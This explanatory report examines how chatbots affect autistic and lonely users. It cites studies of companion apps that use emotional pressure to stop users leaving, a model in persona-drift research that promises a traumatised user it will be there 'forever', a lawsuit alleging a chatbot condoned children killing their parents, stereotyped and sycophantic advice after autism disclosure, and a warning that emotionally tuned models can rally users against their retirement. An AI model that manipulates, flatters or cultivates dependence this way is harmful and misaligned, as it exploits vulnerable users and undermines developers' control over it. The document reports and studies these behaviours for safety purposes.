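PolyBuzz put emotional pressure on the user in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The other five apps applied this pressure after only a brief chat.

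The researchers identified six tactics, one of which was to ignore the goodbye. They tested the other five, along with a neutral reply, on 1,161 adults who had just used a chatbot for 15 minutes.

| Tactic | Part of the reply | Average messages sent afterwards | Average extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral goodbye) | "Goodbye and take care." | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Hinting at something unsaid | "I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
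| Acting out physical restraint | "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Demanding an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Complaining that it is too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Claiming to need the user | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger led people to write back after every tactic. Enjoyment wasn't why they stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, 75.4% of people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 42.8% replied politely. One person offered to come back after eight in the evening.

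Guilt did not explain why people stayed, but these participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, a woman who treated her chatbot as a romantic partner told it she felt "really guilty" about not making more time for it.

A cold goodbye is also a mistake, since Kirk and colleagues' coldest chatbot was the most likely to leave people feeling worse after a farewell. A good farewell is friendly and asks for nothing, such as "Goodbye, Priya. Good luck with the interview tomorrow." It shouldn't end with a question or an offer of one more tip. If the user needs to know something urgent, the assistant should say it immediately: "Goodbye. Please don't take the two tablets together until you've checked with a pharmacist."

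De Freitas and colleagues tested companion apps rather than general assistants. A developer can run the same test on an assistant by sending it several hundred goodbyes and counting the replies that give the user a reason to stay.

### How to suggest other people without sending the user away

Even sensible advice to seek human help can go wrong. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study, P11, told her chatbot, Lexa, about serious problems at home. Lexa encouraged her to see a therapist and said she could do so without worrying about burdening people. She replied that she was beginning to hate herself and couldn't afford a therapist, so the suggestion reminded her of help she couldn't get.

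Telling her to talk to her family would have been no better, because her stepfather was violating boundaries and her mother wasn't supporting her. An assistant should suggest a particular person only if the user has described that person as safe or helpful. Otherwise it should ask who, if anyone, the user feels comfortable contacting.

General reminders about the value of human connection may not do much to reduce dependence. In Fang and colleagues' trial, about 23% of the text version's messages contained such reminders, more than in either voice version. Yet text users were more emotionally dependent than voice users at the end of the trial, after adjustment for time spent. This result gives developers no reason to expect that more reminders will reduce dependence, though it doesn't show that the reminders caused it.

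Assistants often redirect users with a message like, "I'm not able to give you the support you need. You should talk to someone else, such as a friend or a therapist." A literal reader could reasonably conclude that the conversation is over and that they were wrong to start it. They also have to work out whom to contact and what to say, when they may be exhausted.

If the user has already mentioned a supportive sister called Ana, the assistant could write:

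"You haven't done anything wrong by telling me this, and we can keep talking about it. I think Ana should know too, because I can't visit you or notice if things get worse. You said she answers texts quickly. You could send her, 'I've had a bad week. Can we talk tonight?' If you don't want to ask Ana, you can tell me roughly where you live and I'll look for free or low-cost services you can text."

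In this version, the assistant says that the conversation can continue, then mentions other people and gives a reason that has nothing to do with the user being a burden. It also takes the cost into account. The assistant should offer to search only if it can, and should check that a service is still open and accepts people in the user's situation. It needn't repeat the suggestion in every reply. If the user says no, it can ask what makes contacting Ana difficult and help with that.

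The assistant can help the user rehearse a difficult conversation. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that people already use chatbots for this, partly because it doesn't burden anybody. The posts can't show how often the practice helps. The Noora trial is better evidence that it can carry over to conversations with people.

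Suppose a user wants to ask a flatmate to stop playing music after eleven. The assistant could ask what the flatmate is like and what the user would accept, then help write an opening sentence. Next it could play the flatmate, saying clearly when the role-play starts and ends, and give at least one awkward answer, such as "You're the only one who minds." Afterwards it could help the user choose a time to talk to the flatmate.

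Rehearsal can become another way to avoid the conversation. If a user comes back for a fifth practice without having spoken to the flatmate, the assistant can ask what is stopping them. A text message might be easier, and some users will decide that the music isn't worth an argument. Users who have the conversation may want to talk about how it went, but the assistant shouldn't send notifications to find out.

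### How to ask about suicide

*Assessment of Suicidal Behaviors Among Individuals With Autism Spectrum Disorder in Denmark* (2021), a study of the Danish population by Kõlves, Fitzgerald and colleagues, found that autistic people attempted suicide and died by suicide at more than three times the rate of non-autistic people. An assistant that talks to many lonely autistic users will sometimes be talking to someone who is thinking of suicide.

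Indirect questions about suicide are risky with users who take words literally. A person who plans to die may answer "yes" to "Are you safe?" because the front door is locked and nobody is threatening them. "Are you thinking of hurting yourself?" is also unclear, because some people hurt themselves without wanting to die, and a person who wants a painless death may answer "no". The assistant should ask, "Are you thinking about killing yourself? You can answer yes, no or I don't know."

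None of the 13 studies reviewed in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about suicide. The studies did not involve chatbots, but they are a good reason not to avoid the word, even if some developers worry that such a direct question could put the idea into someone's head.

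If the answer is yes, the next message should be short and say exactly what to do. For a user in the United States, it could be: "I'm glad you told me. If you might act on this today, call 911 now. You can also call or text 988 to reach a trained crisis counsellor. Is there someone near you who could stay with you? You can keep writing to me while you contact them." The option to text matters to people who find phone calls difficult. "Reach out to someone you trust" is much weaker, because a person who trusts nobody may conclude no help is available to them.

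The assistant should also ask the direct question when it can't tell whether a phrase is a figure of speech. If someone writes "this spreadsheet makes me want to die" and then says they were joking, it can accept the answer and return to the spreadsheet. During role-play, it should step out of character before asking.

A Texas lawsuit alleges that a chatbot pushed a distressed user away from other people. In December 2024, the mother of a 17-year-old autistic boy known in court papers as J.F. sued the company behind Character.AI and Google. According to the complaint, he withdrew from his family and began to harm himself after he started using the app. When he complained that his parents limited his screen time, a chatbot allegedly told him that it wasn't surprised when children killed their parents after years of abuse.

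In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with families in several states, including Texas. A settlement doesn't establish whether the chatbots caused J.F.'s decline. As with Jacob Irwin, the part autism played is unknown. But the alleged reply would be dangerous for any angry teenager, and especially for one who took it as a serious comment on his parents.

A safer assistant would acknowledge that the limit is frustrating and ask what he wanted to do with the extra time. It could then help him propose a different one to his parents. If he described violence or abuse at home, it should take that seriously and name a child protection service instead of telling him to work things out with his parents.

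## How steady must the character be, and what happens when it changes?

A developer should keep an assistant's character steady within a conversation and warn users before replacing the model behind it. No experiment has tested whether such changes hurt autistic users more than others. The evidence is mainly one detailed case, a survey run by campaigners, and the observation that many autistic people prefer predictability. But sudden changes have clearly distressed some users, autistic and non-autistic, and warning them takes a company little effort.

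### Three kinds of change

| Change | Cause | What the user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Drift within a conversation | The user's messages pull the model away from its usual character | A careful assistant starts making promises |
| Differences between conversations | Memory, settings and chance vary, though the model is the same | Yesterday's warm assistant is brisk today |
| Replacement | The company substitutes a model with different training | Every conversation sounds different from now on |

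Differences between conversations can surprise people because the assistant seems to be one continuous partner. But a language model by itself keeps nothing from one request to the next, as Bertina and Shakeri (2026) explain in *Irresponsible Counselors*. It chooses its words partly at random, and it can draw on earlier chats only if the product supplies saved notes. Without those notes, the same model can sound like someone else.

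A company can also switch models in the middle of a chat. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that ChatGPT might do this when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). He said the switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Being able to ask only helps people who suspect a switch. Others may think the tone changed because they said something wrong.

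### How a persona drifts

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure drift inside a model. They had three open models answer the same 240 questions in up to 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard, and also as their ordinary selves. Each time, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They then subtracted one average from the other:

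Assistant axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations in other roles

The result is a direction in the model's activations. The further a reply lies along it, the more the model is behaving like its usual Assistant.

Other AI models then played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, lasting up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with coding or writing, but all three drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

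The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on momentum from earlier turns. The model tended to drift away when users confided something painful or pressed it to describe its inner experience, and to return when they asked practical questions.

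A model playing an angel is about as far from the Assistant as one playing a demon, so drift isn't always harmful. But the further a model had drifted, the more often it gave a harmful answer to the next question (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). In one simulated conversation, a traumatised user confided in the model Qwen, which replied, "I'm here. Always." When the user decided never to talk to anyone else, it replied, "I will be with you forever". A model can therefore start to promise to stay forever in conversations where the user is likely to rely on it.

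Lu and colleagues reduced drift by setting a minimum position on the axis. If the minimum is 10 and the activations fall to 7, the program adds 3 in the Assistant's direction; if they are at 12, it changes nothing. In the two models they tested, this cut harmful replies to manipulative role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability, including one of emotional intelligence. When they replayed the conversation with the traumatised user with this minimum in place, Qwen still offered support but also encouraged contact with other people.

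No real users, autistic or otherwise, took part in these conversations. The models were also smaller than the leading ones and did not use step-by-step reasoning, so current assistants may drift less. Developers can check their own assistant by running long, emotional test conversations and counting the promises it makes.

### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

Replacement affects far more people at once. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it, and the company then withdrew it twice:

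- **7 August 2025:** OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT, which Willison (2025) called a big surprise in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. During the launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.
- **Within days:** After protests under the hashtag #keep4o, OpenAI restored the model for paying users.
- **29 January 2026:** OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that feedback from its users had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.
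- **13 February 2026:** GPT-4o left ChatGPT, 15 days after the announcement.
- **11 March 2026:** OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 too, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Anyone who had moved to it from GPT-4o in February had to move again within a month.

Even 0.1% of users can be a lot of people, since it amounts to 100,000 out of every 100 million. The Star's *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026) reports that a petition to keep the model drew more than 20,000 signatures. The reporter heard from 41 people who were mourning it, most of whom saw their AI as a friend or confidant. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, compared the loss for some of them to losing a pet or a friend.

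Grief was only part of the protest. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks; some did both. Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced on users, 52% also included demands for rights or a say in the decision, compared with about 15% of the others. Those 31 posts were no more likely than the others to express grief or betrayal. Giving people a choice of model might therefore address the complaint about control without doing much for those who are grieving.

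Many protesters called the newer models cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims, which it says no published study had done, and concluded that the models had not become less empathetic. If that is right, users were reacting to something else. Their distress would be no less real, but making the new model warmer might not help.

### Does sameness matter more to autistic users?

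There are good reasons to think a change in the assistant's character might be harder on these users. Insistence on sameness is one of the behaviours clinicians look for when they diagnose autism. If Vicente and colleagues are right that autistic people are less certain what others will say, a familiar assistant saves them some of the effort of predicting it. A literal reader may also have learned that one model's "you might want to" means "do this", and a new model might use the phrase differently. Someone with few other confidants also loses more when the assistant changes.

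All of this is inference. The most direct data come from *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025), which surveyed 645 people in December 2025, between the model's return and its retirement. Of the 549 who used or had used GPT-4o, 359 (65%) reported a disability or health condition. The autism data cover 78 autistic people who were still using it. The table shows what they said they gained from the model.

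| Benefit | Share of the 78 autistic users |
|---|---|
| Communicating naturally, without "translating" | 87% |
| Having a literal, detailed style understood | 72% |
| Space to stop hiding autistic traits | 65% |
| Predictable interaction that reduces mental effort | 54% |

Predictability came last, though more than half of them chose it. In answer to another question, 62% said they would lose essential daily routines without GPT-4o. These users may have valued being understood even more than sameness. If so, they would more easily accept a new model that understood them equally well.

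In a rough comparison from the survey, 55% of current users with a condition said they had gone without needed support at a critical moment because of worries about model switching, compared with 35% of those without one. But people's ratings out of 10 of how well their lives were going fell by similar amounts in both groups after August 2025 (4.1 points and 3.8). "Condition" covers far more than autism, and people rated the earlier periods from memory.

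None of these figures show how common autism is among GPT-4o's users, or even among the protesters. Duchesne and Xu belong to the campaign, and they recruited through its hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. They report that about 95% of the users with conditions who had tried to replace GPT-4o found no adequate alternative, but people who had happily moved to another model had little reason to read a complaints forum.

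QOSHE's *Some ChatGPT Users Say Swapping Out Models* (2025), a partial copy of a Forbes article, describes Shiely Amaya, an autistic campaigner. GPT-4o had invented a fairy called Luma to encourage her before a maths exam, which she passed with 87%. She knew that Luma wasn't real. Toning down the model's warmth hurt her because it seemed to mirror "the way that society disregards and dismisses autistic people".

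Predictability can also weaken attachment. Elías López, the autistic man who practised conversation with Paradot, told Scientific American that when he got too immersed in a character's flirting, its predictable replies broke his immersion. A steady character may be easier to use without making people more attached.

A fair test would delay an update for a randomly chosen half of a large group of users and compare how the change affected autistic and non-autistic users. Companies often release updates in stages, so this should be practical.

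### Andrea and Xander

*Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) describes in much more detail how a change can affect one autistic person, a middle-aged businesswoman called Andrea. Hollis found her through Reddit's Replika forum in May 2025, and they corresponded by email and direct message until October. Hollis kept a log to reflect on her own part in the exchange.

Andrea described Xander, her Replika companion, as her first real friend "in decades". They communicated in writing, which she preferred. Xander was patient with her through burnout and sensory overload, and she could drop the non-autistic manner she kept up at work. Then an update changed Xander's way of speaking, gender, memory and relationship to her. A reset brought back only the name. Andrea tried prompts and old conversation logs, as other users advised, and turned to ChatGPT, Nomi and Gemini, but nothing restored the bond.

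Hollis interprets this as disenfranchised grief, the sociologist Kenneth Doka's term for grief that other people don't recognise and the mourner can't express openly. "I try not to cry in front of my husband," Andrea wrote. Even her therapist, a grief specialist, only sometimes acknowledged the loss. It was also an ambiguous loss, one with no clear ending, because the altered Xander still existed and Andrea could not bring herself to delete it. She was still paying for two subscriptions, though she had tried to get a refund.

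This is one person's story, and Hollis had little way to check it, including basic details about Andrea. It can't show how often updates cause such grief or whether autism made Andrea's worse. Replika users in general called their companions "lobotomized" after the company removed erotic role-play in 2023. The case does suggest that a husband, a career and a therapist don't necessarily protect someone from this kind of loss.

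### When the company closes

The company Embodied designed Moxie, a small robot with a toddler's proportions and large green eyes, to teach social skills to autistic children. Embodied's founder, Paolo Pirjanian, told Scientific American that children could easily "think of it as a real being", and that the company was trying to make it engaging but not quite so lifelike.

In December 2024, Embodied told customers that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through. Its robot Moxie, which cost about $800, relied on the company's servers to hold a conversation, so it would soon stop working, and families could generally not expect refunds. Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain the news to their children. Some parents posted videos of children crying. The company later released OpenMoxie, software that lets owners run the robot through their own computer, though setting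 it up takes some technical skill.

The letter was sensible, but families needed it when they bought the robot. In Van Der Steen and colleagues' trial, children learned in the first session how they would say goodbye. A company that sells a companion to children could likewise explain from the start that the companion may stop working one day, and prepare software like OpenMoxie before running out of money.

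### Which remedies would help?

A person who has built daily routines around an assistant needs time to adapt when it changes. Hollis suggests giving perhaps 30 days' notice before a major change in personality. ChatGPT users got about half that before GPT-4o's retirement, while developers who had built products on a version of the model got roughly three months, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*.

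The notice should also make clear whether the decision is final. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts on losing AI companions. People who thought the loss was reversible tended to get stuck trying to fix it, while those who thought it was final more often reflected and moved on. The pattern has exceptions, and the posts can't establish cause. Still, OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 may have led people to believe that enough protest would bring GPT-4o back, which would have made its retirement the following February harder to accept.

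Keeping the old version available for a while lets people compare the two models and switch when they are ready. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes how business and education customers can turn on selected older models for a limited transition period. Individual users could have the same option, though it may only postpone the loss for someone who is grieving.

Exported memories are most useful for practical things, such as a morning checklist or instructions for rewriting emails. They are less reliable for recovering a companion. One user in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study partly recreated a companion on Gemini. Another kept loading archived conversations into a chatbot, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again", and felt unable to stop. For some people, the companion can't be separated from the model. One of the protesters Lai studied wrote, "Without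 the 4o, he's not Rui." A company should therefore describe an export as a copy of the user's notes and conversations, and never suggest that it contains the companion.

A plain explanation is the cheapest remedy and would probably help literal readers most. For example:

"On 13 February, we will replace the model that writes this assistant's replies. This decision is final. Your saved notes and instructions will stay. The new replies will probably be shorter and less playful, and no setting will make them exactly like the old ones. You can try the new model now and switch back to the old one until 13 February. Nothing you did caused this change."

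The last sentence is for people who tend to blame themselves. "We're making your experience even better" would be a poor substitute, because a user whose experience got worse would have to work out whether they were to blame.

### Should a company preserve a harmful character?

In Duchesne and Xu's survey, 90% of current GPT-4o users wanted a binding commitment to keep the model permanently. Such a commitment would protect bad characters as well as good ones. Given the choice, some users would surely have kept the flattering April 2025 version that OpenAI withdrew. Popularity is a poor safeguard, since Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer the replies that distort their judgement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who warns that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

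That warning is serious, but a company could use it to dismiss every complaint, because the more upset users were, the more dangerous the model would seem. Duchesne and Xu object that policies against emotional reliance fail to distinguish unhealthy dependence from a disabled person's use of a helpful tool. A company should have to show what harm a model does, for example by publishing the model's results on tests of flattery or of replies to delusional beliefs.

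Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that AI companies should not cut off access to a model without warning unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. That exception is too narrow. A company should immediately withdraw a model that encourages suicide or feeds delusions, even if it threatens only a few people, and explain why the same day. It can keep an older model available for a fixed transition period if the model passes current safety tests. It may be able to keep some of the older model's style for longer, such as its short paragraphs or numbered steps, but warmth is harder to preserve safely because it can come with flattery.

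The way staff talk about a model's retirement matters too. Wu quotes a post, later deleted by its writer, in which a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it "dies soon". The criticism of its alignment might have been the start of a useful explanation, but the wish for its death could only hurt people who were about to lose something they cared about.

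### A true version of "I'll always be here"

An assistant can offer something reassuring without promising permanence. In an ordinary conversation, it could write: "You can come back and write to me whenever the service is working." If a user asks directly whether it will always be there, the answer should be fuller:

"No, I can't promise that. You can write here whenever the service is working, but the company may change or replace this model, and my replies might then sound different. I don't know of a date for that. Would you like to make a list of what has helped you that you can keep?"

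The sentence about the date is true only if the developer hasn't set one. A model can't learn its retirement date from training that ended before anyone chose it, so the developer should add the date to the assistant's instructions once it is set.

A distressed person needs a shorter answer, with the most useful part first: "You can keep writing to me now. This service sometimes stops working, so let's also choose one person or helpline you could contact tonight."

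## Should the assistant behave differently once it knows that a user is autistic?

An assistant should adapt when users say what they need, but the word "autistic" alone shouldn't decide what it recommends. In the largest test so far, six models advised declining a social invitation 74% of the time when the user mentioned being autistic, and 35% of the time otherwise. Some autistic adults found this caution protective, while others found it infantilising. A request such as "tell me directly when I'm wrong" is a better basis for adapting, because it specifies what to change and users can make it without a diagnosis.

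### What six models advised

The test comes from *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, an audit led by Caleb Wohn, an autistic computer scientist at Virginia Tech. The researchers collected 12 stereotypes of autistic people, including that they are introverted, obsessive, dangerous, creative and uninterested in romance. For each one, they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable answers. In the "introverted" dilemma, the user feels drained after a long day and is deciding whether to join coworkers for drinks or politely decline.

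Six models then wrote 20 variations of each dilemma, making 120 scenarios per stereotype. Every model answered each scenario ten times under each of four conditions:

- the user gives no personal information,
- the user says they are autistic,
- the user claims the stereotyped trait, such as being introverted,
- the user claims the opposite trait, such as being outgoing.

That comes to about 345,000 replies (12 × 120 × 4 × 10 × 6). The two trait conditions were used to check that the scenarios worked. If calling oneself introverted didn't change the advice, the scenario couldn't show whether a model assumed that autistic people are introverted. Stating a trait significantly changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, and mentioning autism did so in 36.

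The effect of mentioning autism was most consistent for four stereotypes. The percentages below pool the replies of all six models.

| Stereotype | Advice | Autism not mentioned | Autism mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted | Decline the invitation | 35.1% | 74.2% |
| Obsessive | Stick with a favourite | 41.7% | 82.2% |
| Uninterested in romance | Don't pursue it for now | 33.9% | 45.7% |
| Dangerous | Avoid a confrontation | 36.2% | 42.8% |

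On average, mentioning autism made a model about 2.4 times as likely to advise a user to decline an invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's advice changed most. It advised declining 15.5% of the time when autism wasn't mentioned and 74.4% of the time when it was. The change was so large because the model rarely advised other users to decline. Its rate for autistic users was within the other models' range of 61% to 84%.

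Disclosing autism also had a stronger effect than describing the traits autism supposedly implies. The models advised declining 74.2% of the time when users said only that they were autistic, and 55.1% of the time when users described themselves as introverted, shy or similar.

Some stereotypes had little influence. Mentioning autism barely changed advice about whether to attempt an intellectually difficult task, and it made GPT-4o-mini more likely to back a user's unusual idea (82% versus 70%). The effect of mentioning autism often didn't match the effect of the stereotyped trait, so stereotypes can't fully explain the results. Wohn and colleagues suggest that models may also be sycophantic, giving autistic users the answer they supposedly want to hear.

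The test was artificial because the models had to choose A or B and couldn't ask a question, whereas a real user might explain which parts of a party are difficult. There is also no correct rate of declining invitations, and a drained person may be right to go home. But a model that changes its recommendation this much because of one word is relying on an assumption about the person that may be wrong.

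### Protective or infantilising?

The researchers showed examples of these differences to 11 formally diagnosed autistic adults. One appreciated the caution because they didn't want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another said such advice keeps a person safe but is "not helping you be you". When a model discouraged a user from asking someone out, one participant was furious, while another thought the advice made some sense in that situation. The same person sometimes welcomed caution in one scenario and resented it in another.

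Eugenia Rho, who supervised the research, summed up the problem as "One user's bias could be another user's personalization" (Petrova, 2026, *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice*). A rule that always encouraged autistic users to go out would repeat the mistake in the other direction. The right advice depends on whether the person wants company that evening, which the assistant can't determine from a diagnosis.

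The interviews also suggest that users will struggle to notice the problem. Several participants assumed from the charts that the models were being condescending, then judged them more kindly after reading the models' explanations. One was surprised that the stated reason was the autistic person's comfort. But a considerate explanation doesn't prove that the recommendation was sound. Ordinary users also see only one reply, not the charts, so they can't tell whether it would have been different if they hadn't mentioned autism.

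One participant recommended asking every question twice, once with the autism disclosure and once without it. That is a lot of work for someone who wants help with a party invitation, but a developer can run the same comparison thousands of times before releasing a model.

Advising people not to mention their autism wouldn't solve the problem either. Most participants said they would mention it when asking for relationship advice, and one planned to tell ChatGPT as soon as the interview ended. They expected the information to be useful, so an assistant that ignored it completely could seem dismissive.

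### ChatGPT's picture of autistic people

A simulation points to an assumption that may lie behind some of this advice. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* had GPT-4o-mini play four college students with four hours to finish a group assignment. One student was autistic, and the others knew it. The researchers gave each character the autistic role in turn, ran 120 simulations and questioned the characters after their conversations.

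Non-autistic characters reported difficulties in 58.24% of conversations with an autistic partner and 43.23% of those with a non-autistic one. They said they treated autistic characters differently because of their autism 76.96% of the time. On scales of 10, the autistic characters reported very little difference in how they were treated (2.18) and rated the quality of their treatment highly (9.21). ChatGPT often portrayed them as grateful for extra patience and at risk of becoming overwhelmed without it. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT represents autistic people as socially dependent and able to collaborate only when others make allowances for them.

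Some of the questions encouraged such answers by asking directly whether a partner's autism had caused difficulties. The comparison between 58% and 43% is more convincing, since that question had the same wording for every pair and didn't mention autism. Even so, the study had one small model write fiction about students and didn't test what it would say to an autistic user.

The assumption could also affect autistic people through the advice others receive. If a manager asks how to work with an autistic employee, a model that accounts for only one person's needs may recommend patience and leave out the question of what the employee thinks of the manager's instructions. The researchers suggest using the double empathy problem as a design principle, so that the model's advice covers what both people could change. Users may not notice a distorted portrayal of autism. In *NeuroBridge*, most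 of the 12 non-autistic participants thought the program portrayed autism accurately, though autistic advisers had helped to design it.

### Do newer models do the same?

Newer models have replaced all six in the audit, including GPT-4o-mini, which the simulation also used. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) is the closest test of later models. It covers a GPT-5 chat model and Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither of which is still the latest. It measures whether a model encourages masking, for instance when a user whose boss tells them to "read the room" asks how to force themselves to act more normal. It doesn't repeat the audit's choices about parties and dates.

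Gupta and Buryi compared three set-ups. In the first, the model received no background information. In the second, it received a profile with a diagnosis, traits and communication preferences. In the third, it received the profile plus four instructions, including one not to advise users to mask. Two AI judges scored how much the replies encouraged masking, from 0 (not at all) to 4.

| Model | No profile | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
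|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 chat | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

When given the profile, the models used more headings and far fewer words like "maybe" and "might", but they encouraged masking about as much as before. Only the explicit instructions made a clear difference, reducing the scores by 36% to 44%. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will work out what to do from a description of the user.

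The test can't show that newer models have stopped stereotyping autistic people, because its two judges didn't agree reliably on whether replies were stereotyped or infantilising, and no autistic person rated the replies. A ban on advice about masking, or hiding autistic traits, can also become paternalistic. An autistic person who wants to know what an interviewer expects should get an answer, along with the likely downsides of masking, and should decide for themselves whether one interview is worth the effort.

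### Four ways to adapt

A developer can use one clear style for everybody, let users choose settings, respond to the needs they state, or infer autism from how they write.

| Design | Accuracy | Privacy | Autonomy | Who it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clear style | Makes no guess about the person, but may not suit them | Needs no disclosure | Leaves nothing to adjust | People who need something unusual |
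| Chosen settings | Good if people know what suits them | Can store a preference without a diagnosis | High | People who never open the settings |
| Stated needs | Best when the need is specific | Can reveal a disability, and memory may keep it | High | People who can't yet describe what they need |
| Inference | Likely to produce many false labels | Creates sensitive information the user never gave | Low, especially if hidden | Autistic people whose writing doesn't fit the pattern |

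One clear style for all users is the best starting point, because plain phrasing helps many people who aren't autistic. It also helps autistic people who don't know they are autistic or would rather not tell a technology company. But some people want a short answer, while others need every step written out.

**Settings** can deal with such differences. Some of the autistic adults in the audit's interviews wanted a menu where they could enter their traits or goals themselves. Wohn and colleagues also discuss a slider that would make advice more comforting or more encouraging of new opportunities. But such a slider could determine what the assistant recommends. Someone who chose "comforting" during a bad week might hear "stay at home" for months afterwards and take it as independent advice. Settings for length, directness and order are safer because they leave the assistant free to recommend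 whatever fits the facts.

**Stating needs** rather than a diagnosis is closer to how many disabled people already use assistants. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Only one reported autism or another form of neurodivergence, so the study provides little evidence about autistic people in particular. When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, half first described an instruction rather than a diagnosis. One participant, who has an anxiety disorder, asks for constructive comments on their writing but doesn't mention anxiety when they need a bibliography formatted.

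A diagnosis is less reliable than a direct instruction because the assistant has to work out what follows from it. One participant had told an assistant that they had muscular dystrophy and used a wheelchair, yet when they felt unwell it suggested they get up and take a walk. An instruction such as "Don't suggest anything that involves standing" would have stated the limit directly. An autistic user could likewise write, "Give me the main point first, and don't soften criticism of my work."

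An assistant with memory can apply even a useful instruction in the wrong conversation. The same participant once mentioned that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. The assistant then kept adding a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the cap on a water bottle, even when no caregiver was there. Similarly, an autistic user who wants blunt criticism of their code may not want the same bluntness on the day of a funeral. The assistant should therefore include what the request applies to in the note it saves, such as "prefers direct criticism of code", and let the user see and delete the note.

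Saving the label "autistic" is riskier. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models and found that they interpreted identical emotional situations differently depending on the user profile in memory. Users may also not realise that such a profile exists. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without being asked, and had stored health-related information about 35% of the users.

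Writing style is probably a weak clue to whether a user is autistic, so inferring it may not be a good way to help people who don't know that they are. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general forums. The general posts were much longer, but the groups differed only slightly in sentence length, word length and how predictable the text was. These are crude measures, and the forum a person posts in doesn't prove whether they are autistic. A more sophisticated program might find better clues, though some could just be mentions of autism.

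Even a fairly good program for identifying autistic users would mislabel many people. *NeuroBridge* cites an estimate that 1 in 45 American adults is autistic. Suppose 4,500 people use an assistant, including 100 who are autistic, and the program identifies 80% of the autistic users while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It would flag 80 autistic people and 440 who aren't, so only about 15% of the people it flagged would be autistic. It would also miss 20 autistic people, perhaps including some who have learned to write like everyone else.

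Even a correct guess could do harm by revealing something a person has hidden from an employer or never suspected. For *Using #ActuallyAutistic on Twitter for Precision Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Jaiswal and Washington (2024) collected about 6.5 million tweets to train a program to identify autistic people. In a later correction, *Addendum*, Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues (2024) raised ethical concerns about collecting such posts without consent and said they had deleted the data and the models.

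Taheri and colleagues propose that an assistant should show users any disability it infers, so they can confirm, correct or discard it. That is better than keeping the guess secret, but it would still be alarming to ask for help with an email and be told "You may be autistic." The assistant can respond to the immediate problem without diagnosing anyone. For example, if a user keeps asking what its suggestions mean, it can offer to make them more explicit.

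The assistant should therefore have a clear default style, offer a few settings to adjust it, and pay close attention to needs that users state themselves. It shouldn't try to infer whether a user is autistic.

### One party invitation, four designs

Suppose a user writes, "I'm autistic. My colleague Leila has invited me to her birthday party on Friday. Should I go?" The replies below are invented and untested.

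With one clear style, the recommendation would be the same whether or not the user had mentioned autism:

"I can't tell yet, because it depends on whether you'd enjoy seeing Leila and her friends. If you would, I'd suggest going for an hour. If you wouldn't, you can write, 'Thank you for inviting me. I can't come, but I hope you have a good evening.' What is making you unsure?"

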